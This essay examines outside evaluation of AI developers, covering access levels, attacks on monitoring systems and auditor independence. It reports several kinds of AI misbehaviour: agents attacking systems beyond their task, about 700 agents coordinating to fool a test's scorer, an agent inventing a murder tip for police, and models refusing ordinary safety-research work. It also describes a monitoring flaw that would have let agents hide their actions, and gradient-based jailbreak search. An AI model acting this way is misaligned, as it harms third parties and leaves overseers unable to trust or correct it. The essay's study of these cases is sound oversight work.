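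In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its task in 12% of runs, a fault that did not show up in the test OpenAI advertised. More explicit instructions about internet access cut the rate to 0.4%, so UK AISI found both the fault and an easy way to reduce it. The result is useful, even though the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation makes the 12% hard to apply elsewhere. The finding did not stop the launch, and it may not have been what led OpenAI to expand its system card later.

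UK AISI has also observed faults that make models less useful to safety researchers. Anthropic wrote in its Opus 4.6 sabotage report, in a passage METR quotes, that earlier models sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research, especially in UK AISI's tests. Anthropic had not found this a significant obstacle in its own work, and the refusals had fallen significantly by Opus 4.6. UK AISI apparently saw more refusals because it gave the models different work than Anthropic's staff did.

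### Attacks on monitoring, and an incident

Outsiders have tested the monitoring systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed (METR, 2026). None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on the same kind of work at OpenAI and also found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* (2026).

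These exercises give the clearest evidence that outsiders find things developers have missed, since the people running the systems did not know about the weaknesses. They do not show how much the discoveries matter. A skilled person with three weeks will probably find weaknesses in any complicated system, even a well-run one. The number found would be more informative if the developer's own staff had first spent three weeks looking.

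The investigation of the Hugging Face attack began after the harm was done. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, mostly on the events of 7 to 13 July. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Semafor. They found that roughly 700 agents joined the attacks, which were part of a wider effort to fool the software that scored a hacking test.

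If all three investigators had worked eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each agent's record, even if they had read none of the messages. Many of the records contained millions of tokens, and a person reading at an ordinary speed needs about 50 hours to read one million. This explains why the investigators left so much of the analysis to AI agents.

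This probably affects some findings more than others. Agents can count the accounts that posted on a message board, and a person can check a sample of the count. Explaining why the original agents joined in takes judgement, and an AI analyst may miss a strange motive for the same reasons that those agents failed to see anything wrong. Six days was enough time to establish roughly what happened, but not to rule out other explanations. OpenAI's later tests of how agents respond to one another suggest that the company also learned something from the incident.

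### Checks that agreed with the developer

In many outside checks, the reviewer agrees with the developer. For example, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and judged it a low-risk, incremental improvement, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. METR reviewed further sections of Anthropic's reports in October and November 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summed up the October review as questioning the company's method but affirming that the risk was low. In November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, and disputed only whether the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

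That makes five reviews of Anthropic's risk claims in which METR never rejected the main conclusion. We can't tell from these verdicts whether the reviews are too gentle or Anthropic judges its risks well, because if all five claims were true, a perfect checker and one who approves everything would give the same answers. If each claim had a 5% chance of being false, and the claims were unrelated, all five would be true 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The chance is higher still if the claims tend to be true or false together, as claims this closely related probably do.

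The number of objections in a review is not a good measure either. Anthropic resolved some of METR's objections by explaining something privately, so those were gaps in the report rather than mistakes in the company's judgement. Addressing others, such as a request to say which evidence mattered most, would make the argument easier to follow but would not make any model safer. The correction to the claim about training pressure matters more than most of the 23 issues in the first draft, because Anthropic had believed something about its own models that may have been untrue.

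### What developers found themselves

Developers have found serious problems that outside checks did not. Anthropic discovered the eleven-month gap in its own filters. It also found that in January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real organisation's computer during a hacking test, mistaking it for part of the exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the company notified the victim and agreed to let METR investigate this and three similar incidents.

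METR reviewed the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 a few weeks after the January attack, without knowing about the attack. Its reviewers wrote that they were more confident in their verdict because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The attack does not directly contradict them, since it happened in a test and involved an unfinished version of the model, and Anthropic considered it less worrying than the other three. But it shows how an outside check can miss something because the developer missed it. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because the reliability of a report of no incidents depends on how thorough the search was.

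Anthropic has since found smaller cases in its own searches. In October 2026 it published a report on improper actions by its models on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the police through an online form, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026). Anthropic said the message was classed as spam and never reached investigators. The company then restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

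A developer is much better placed than an outsider to find problems like these, because it has all the logs, can search them for months, and has staff who know what normal behaviour looks like. Outsiders seem to do better when the problem lies in an assumption that everyone at the company shares, such as what counts as evidence in a survey. Outsiders can also introduce problems. All four attacks on real organisations happened in evaluations built by Irregular, an outside company, where the models had internet access they were not supposed to have.

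### What does not get published

The published checks may not be typical of all outside checks. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft from its post about gpt-oss, though METR said this didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic could veto the March and May 2026 reviews.

A few vetoes could make the published record look noticeably better. Suppose 20 of 100 outside checks find a severe problem and developers block publication of half of those 20. Readers then see 90 checks, 10 of which (11%) found a severe problem, although the true share is 20%. If developers block all 20, the published record shows no severe problems.

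Nothing METR has published suggests that Anthropic suppressed a review. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing each report, so readers would have noticed if a review never appeared. The Frontier Risk Report offered less protection, because any of the four companies could have silently left the project before approving the use of its private information. The companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement, but METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its main conclusion. Each omission may be reasonable, but together they make the companies look somewhat better than the evaluators' notes would.

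Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed two of that report's sections, but the rest had no outside review by METR or at the Trust's request.

### How to measure what outsiders add

Regulators could use planted faults to find careless verifiers, and planted faults would also be the best way to measure what outside checkers add. Someone independent of both the developer and the checkers would plant faults in copies of a model, its monitoring system or the company's records, and leave other copies clean to count false alarms. The developer's staff and the checkers would then search separately, without knowing how many faults there were.

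The important measure is the share of the developer's misses that the outsiders catch, which their total score does not show. Suppose the developer and the outsiders each find 70 of 100 planted faults. If their errors are unrelated, the outsiders will find about 21 of the 30 faults that the developer missed. If both teams search in the same way, the outsiders may find none of the 30.

Measuring precisely how often outside checks catch what developers miss requires many faults. If the developer misses 30 faults and outsiders catch 24 of them, the best estimate of the outsiders' catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. In the earlier illustration, a check had to catch about 82% of false claims when the harm from a failure would be 100 times the benefit, and this result could not show whether the check met that threshold. When the harm would be 1,000 times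 the benefit, the threshold rose to about 98%. To show that they met it, outsiders would have to find all of about 150 faults that the developer had missed. Few organisations would have the resources to run such a test for each new model, but several developers and evaluators could pool their results over some years.

The planted faults must also be as hard to find as real ones. In blind auditing experiments that Anthropic cites, teams found a flaw that researchers had trained into a model. METR thought this was little evidence that teams could find subtle or rare misalignment, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. Planted faults could instead copy real mistakes, such as a filter that has stopped covering part of a product, or a survey answer in the wrong column.

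METR has published a collection of records in which models misbehave in known ways, and UK AISI has used it to test how reliably different monitors detect the misbehaviour, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But METR decided not to use it on Anthropic's monitors, because the misbehaviour in the collection was not the kind Anthropic was looking for. Evaluators will need to build separate collections for different threats.

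The teams can also estimate the total number of faults from the real ones they find, if each keeps a list. Suppose the developer finds 20 faults, the outsiders find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders have found half of the faults on the developer's list, so if they are equally likely to find any fault, their 15 are about half of the total. That suggests about 30 faults, of which the two teams together have found 25. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, and those may be the most dangerous ones.

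An easier step would be for developers to record how likely they think it is that their claim is false, both before and after an outside check, and then publish both estimates. If a developer's estimate never changes, the developer may already know everything the outsiders could tell it, or it may be ignoring them. The planted faults would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

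## How much access a sound check needs

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. An evaluator can start with an ordinary customer account to test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb. But testing whether any model has tried to evade monitoring inside the company requires the company's logs, which customer accounts don't provide.

With black-box access, evaluators can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and internal computations, and usually train it further. Evaluators may also need training data, incident reports and conversations with staff. Developers have reasons to restrict all of these, but each restriction prevents evaluators from reaching some conclusions.

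### Why developers restrict access

**Trade secrets** are a key sticking point in negotiations, according to a source in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models even from the METR staff who work in its offices. Architecture can matter to safety because evaluators often look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, and a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who cannot see the design has to infer from tests whether it does this, or take the company's word.

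Even a model's outputs can reveal its design. Before choosing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a hidden list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix, where *h* is the width of the model. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores is a combination of the same *h* patterns. Someone who collects more than *h* lists can learn *h* by counting the independent patterns among them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on commercial models in 2024. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as an example of what extra access can expose.

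Withholding the scores makes rare behaviour hard to measure. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With the scores, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The calculation only covers wordings the evaluator has thought of, but it can replace thousands of samples.

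Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without filters, so developers rarely let evaluators take a copy. Developers can instead keep the weights on their own computers and offer an interface that returns selected internal data. Without a copy or such an interface, evaluators cannot examine what the model computes or retrain it to bring out suppressed abilities, so they can say little about whether it is hiding something.

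**Hazardous knowledge** is another reason to be cautious about giving access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and that someone could leak ways around the company's filters. But evaluators who get only the protected product will mostly see refusals, so they cannot tell how dangerous the model would be if someone got past the safeguards.

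Anthropic also does not give METR access to **customer data**. Without real conversations, evaluators cannot measure how often the product helps an attacker or check whether their tests resemble what customers do. As a partial fix, an evaluator could write a search program for the company to run on the conversations, and receive only the totals. The evaluator would still have to trust that the company ran the program on all the data.

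**Legal privilege** lets a company keep confidential discussions with its lawyers from opponents in a lawsuit. The company may lose that protection if it shows the discussions to an outsider. OpenAI has particular reason to worry about this because California sued it in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Without access to records of these discussions, an evaluator may not be able to tell what executives knew about a risk, especially if they discussed it mainly through lawyers.

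Release schedules limit how much time evaluators get. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days. Evaluators can run hundreds of copies of a model at once, but they have to study the results of one round of tests before they design the next. After a few days they can report what they found, but they have little basis for concluding that a more patient attacker would find nothing more.

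Companies also fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A contract can forbid evaluators to pass on documents, but they will still remember any good ideas they saw.

Other industries manage similar risks with accounts that expire, logs of every file an auditor opens, supervised reading rooms and escorts. Charnock and colleagues think such measures could probably deal with the security problems, although setting them up takes staff time. They add that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for assessments. That is weak evidence, because companies have mostly volunteered for assessments with limited access.

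One common measure is to show auditors only what they need for their role. But someone has to decide in advance what they need, and evaluators may not know which record matters until they have read it.

### What outputs alone cannot show

In their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a system's outputs can find individual failures but struggle to learn why they happen or where else they might occur.

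White-box access makes attacks on a model more efficient. Suppose an evaluator wants to add 20 tokens to a request so that the model stops refusing it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million ways to change one of the 20. An evaluator without the weights has to try these changes one by one, but an evaluator who has them can calculate a gradient, which estimates from a single pass through the model how much each change would help, and then test only the most promising.

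Attackers are numerous and have months, while a small team of testers may have only a few weeks. Gradients help the team make up for that difference, which is a reason to give it the model's weights even though ordinary attackers don't have them.

Evaluators who can test only the finished product also cannot test its parts separately. If a filter blocks every dangerous request, they never learn whether the model itself would have refused. SecureBio could discover the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI had turned off the external filters.

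Casper and colleagues also ask for what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the code, training data, documentation, and the results of the developer's own tests. This information helps evaluators decide where to look. They want evaluators to state what access they had, because otherwise readers cannot tell how far to trust a clean result.

The argument for white-box access is strongest for claims that a model lacks an ability or a hidden goal. But an evaluator trying to refute a safety claim may need only one bad answer, which a black-box test can find. White-box access is also less useful than it could be, because nobody yet knows how to interpret most of what goes on inside a large model.

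### Three levels of access

Casper also worked with Charnock on a scale for describing evaluators' access. The European Union's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues wanted to specify what that could mean in practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
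| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as token scores or activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: all internals, with the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

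The Code mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative processes" as possible meanings of appropriate access. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they expect the standards to change. Under their definition, even black-box access can reveal a lot, since it can include the model's written reasoning and a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

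The scale covers tests for dangerous capabilities, so unlike the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, it does not indicate what someone needs to check a company's conduct. It can also be hard to apply, because a developer that believes an update is minor may offer AL1 access, and an evaluator with that access may be unable to tell if the developer is wrong. Developers could reduce this problem by occasionally giving evaluators deeper access to models they consider harmless.

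A single level of access can also suit a particular test poorly. A biologist testing whether a model gives useful advice about pathogens may need several weeks and a version without safeguards, but doesn't need gradients. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time separately, and evaluators would benefit from negotiating them separately too.

### Teams that searched for a hidden objective

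The clearest experiment on what deeper access adds is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They gave a model a secret aim and asked teams to find it.

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents they had written about 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these quirks. The language model began to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including quirks it had seen only in the documents. The researchers then trained it not to admit this.

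Four teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden objective. Three got the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read the answers, and did not find the objective.

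This fits Casper's argument, but the experiment was small. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also got both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which mattered more. The training data contained documents that described the quirks in plain language, and there might be no such documents for a model that developed a bad aim by accident.

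Later results are more mixed. In July 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents a similar task. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI investigator with different sets of tools on 56 models, which had 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that generated a wide variety of prompts. This may reflect the limits of AI investigators, since some tools that worked well alone helped little when the investigator had to use them. The result still suggests that evaluators should not accept access to internals as a substitute for time, training data and good prompts.

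Access to a company's code has already helped testers find flaws. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research employees attacked OpenAI's monitoring system. They could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, CNA reports. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. Customers could hardly have found the first flaw, because they have no access to the monitoring system.

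The researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which they left on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public therefore still has only the company's word for the finding most useful to it, that the system is now safer.

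### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who can watch models take shape in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only the highest comes close to this description:

- **Lowest tier.** Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
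- **Middle tier.** Evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact details, but evaluators can challenge the redactions in public.
- **Highest tier.** Evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR's six-person team has company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

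Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The new terms are clearly better than those of METR's earlier reviews. Anthropic could veto the review that METR published in May, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. Since October, Anthropic has had no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, a change that Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

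METR can also question a redaction without revealing what was redacted, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. Readers still do not see the redacted evidence, however, and in METR's November assessment Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative.

SecureBio's terms are harder to defend. Anthropic has good reason to keep details about weapons secret, but it could redact those details without having the power to stop SecureBio from publishing its conclusion. If no review appears, the public will not know whether SecureBio is still working or Anthropic has refused permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

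### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, mostly to find out what those models can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced pilots that cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which outsiders cannot study from the finished product.

Apollo's terms appear in its statements, which Mowshowitz quotes, and in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's at Anthropic.

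| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, and relevant code, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with unedited reasoning; selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
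| For how long | Since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Which staff they may interview | Employees, on Anthropic's description of embedded evaluators | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Who approves the evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
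| What the developer may redact | Narrowly defined information; METR can question this publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluators may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a veto | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | A report on released models only |

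Under the agreement, Transluce can test an internal-only model but cannot publish the results. The public has no other way to get these findings, whereas it can at least try a released model for itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete findings and could act on a bad result that the public never sees.

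Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. This disclosure is one of the best terms in any of the agreements because it lets readers take a refusal into account. It would be useful in every agreement and has no downside for the developer unless the developer refuses something important.

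Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can reasonably object to a report that treats a casual remark as fact, but the rule also lets OpenAI hold back a true account, such as one of a manager who ignored a warning. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't know what information was left out.

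METR's assessment at OpenAI concerns misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). METR will set its own priorities within that run, and can sample saved versions of the model and study records of training, tests and monitoring. It could find serious failures there, but finding none would be little evidence about OpenAI's other training runs. In a footnote to its announcement, quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

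Goodfire may have the deepest technical access, because it will study the internals of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to help with development than to an independent check.

#### The promise and the pilots

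Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access in one of the pilots is not comparable to that.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. People with awkward information may be reluctant to come forward if their employer will hear about it first.

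Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different terms for each group. The different terms make it harder for readers to compare the results, though they are not a fault in themselves, since the groups are studying different things.

OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said that assessors get deep access to the tools and models most important for the claims they are assessing. This is a fair answer for some claims, since Apollo probably doesn't need to read Slack to learn whether one training run rewarded deception. But Apollo will also assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use,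 and its access covers only agreed models and periods. If it finds nothing, the conclusion will apply only to those models and periods.

It may also be too early to judge the pilots. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, although the two sides have not settled the details.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, since a fix can't undo a past violation. Delays also matter more when models change quickly. The usual 90-day wait before publishing a software flaw would be longer than the 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

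### A standard for the terms

Without a common standard, every evaluator has to negotiate its terms from scratch with a company that can choose another evaluator. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

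Under that rule, the access needed depends on the claim, which seems right. Black-box access might be enough to test whether a product refuses dangerous requests, but probably not to look for hidden aims. The rule's weakness is that "sufficient" is vague. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator can both claim to follow it while disagreeing about whether the evaluator should see the training data.

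AEF-1 is useful for reporting even when the two sides disagree. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare the pilots more easily and see which limits recur. A regulator could later turn the most important conditions into legal requirements.

### Proving that a test took place

In some disputes about access, the question is whether the developer ran the stated test on the stated model. Two technologies could let an outsider check this without seeing the weights.

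#### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer designed to keep even the owner from reading or changing its contents. The developer loads the model's encrypted weights, and the evaluator loads encrypted test questions. The hardware hashes the model and the test program, runs the test, and signs the hashes and results with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. The evaluator then checks the signature. This lets the evaluator test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions.

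This slows models down only a little. In 2024, researchers from Phala Network, which sells such services, tested language models on one of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most typical queries took less than 7% longer, and the largest model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, hardly slowed down. Frontier models, however, run on many chips at once, and all of them have to be part of the secure system. A 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret one. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

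A bigger problem is that the developer usually owns the computer. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from widely used enclaves, an attack they named TEE.fail. A developer with such a key could forge the signature on a test result, so evaluators would have more reason to trust an enclave in a building the developer does not control.

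#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of sealed hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the evaluator's questions and returns the answers with a publicly checkable proof that a model matching the commitment produced them.

Such proofs are practical to check because confirming a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices. For two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*, recalculating the product *C* in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers *r* and test whether:

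*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This check takes about 3*n*² multiplications. If *n* is 10,000, the checker needs 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail. Zero-knowledge proofs combine checks like this with cryptography that hides the matrices.

Producing the proof is the slow part. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the size of the model, one 100 times as large would need about 25 hours per run. A test with 1,000 questions would then take nearly three years on one equally fast machine. An agent's task can involve hundreds of runs, which would multiply the time again. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that these tools needed to become more efficient before companies could rely on them for large computations.

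An evaluator could save time by asking for proofs of only some answers. The developer would commit to all 1,000 answers first, and the evaluator would then choose 60 at random. If the developer had faked 5% of the answers, the chance of catching at least one would be about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At 25 hours each, 60 proofs would take one machine about two months, or about a day if 60 machines shared the work.

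#### What a valid proof leaves open

Either technology could establish that a model with a certain fingerprint gave certain answers to certain questions. But a developer could run ten tests and submit a proof only for the one with the best result, unless it had registered all ten beforehand. A proof would also be just as valid if the model had behaved well because it recognised the test.

A proof also cannot show that the test was a good measure of the danger. A developer could have flawlessly proved that GPT-4 Turbo scored low on CyberSecEval 2, but the model did far better once it had the Naptime project's tools. To discover such a difference, evaluators need enough access to change the test.

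## Whether a checker can be independent of the developer it checks

An evaluator who can see everything may still soften a report if the developer pays for it or decides who gets the next assignment. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the auditors of industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

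### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Plants could shop around, so a firm gained customers by being lenient. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but an honest audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

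The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the usual arrangement and changed four things for the rest:

- They chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
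- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of plants, where a false reading would attract little attention. The table gives combined results for all the pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

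| | Readings over the limit, according to the repeat measurements | Readings over the limit, according to the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 44.3% | 15.5% |
| All four changes | 38.5% | 33.1% |

The auditors reported at most about 35% of the violations under the usual arrangement and 86% under the new one. The changes cut false reporting by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The result therefore does not seem to be due to better auditors choosing the better-paid work. How honestly a firm reported depended heavily on who hired, paid and checked it.

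Plants with the new kind of auditor also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

### How far the result carries over to AI

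Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. They also tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They give good reasons to think the changes depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their readings. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe even an auditor it did not choose. And if the fee is too low, even an honest auditor cannot afford to do the work.

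Gujarat's usual audit arrangement already had safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reporting. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. False readings were common despite these rules, though they might have been even more common without them.

The repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy. Pollution auditors measure a known quantity by an agreed method and compare it with a legal limit. An AI evaluator's test of a fixed model can be nearly as easy to repeat, but nobody can go back ten days later and measure whether the risk of catastrophe really was "very low". Secretly planting faults and seeing whether the evaluator reports them could partly make up for this. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman in which an employer tests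 an inspector in the same way.

Some of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made numbers up, whereas an AI evaluator with a public reputation is more likely to give a developer the benefit of the doubt on a difficult judgement, perhaps without noticing. The experiment provides less evidence about that kind of bias. Random assignment would also be harder with only a handful of qualified evaluators and a few large developers.

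Finance offers similar evidence. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. The firm ignored signs of fraud, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. One scandal can't show how often this happens. A study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, is more informative. It compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

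### How AI evaluators get their money

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens. METR also uses these for its wider research and engineering, so a dispute with a developer could disrupt that work as well as an assessment. An evaluator that charges nothing also needs donors, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to meet the need.

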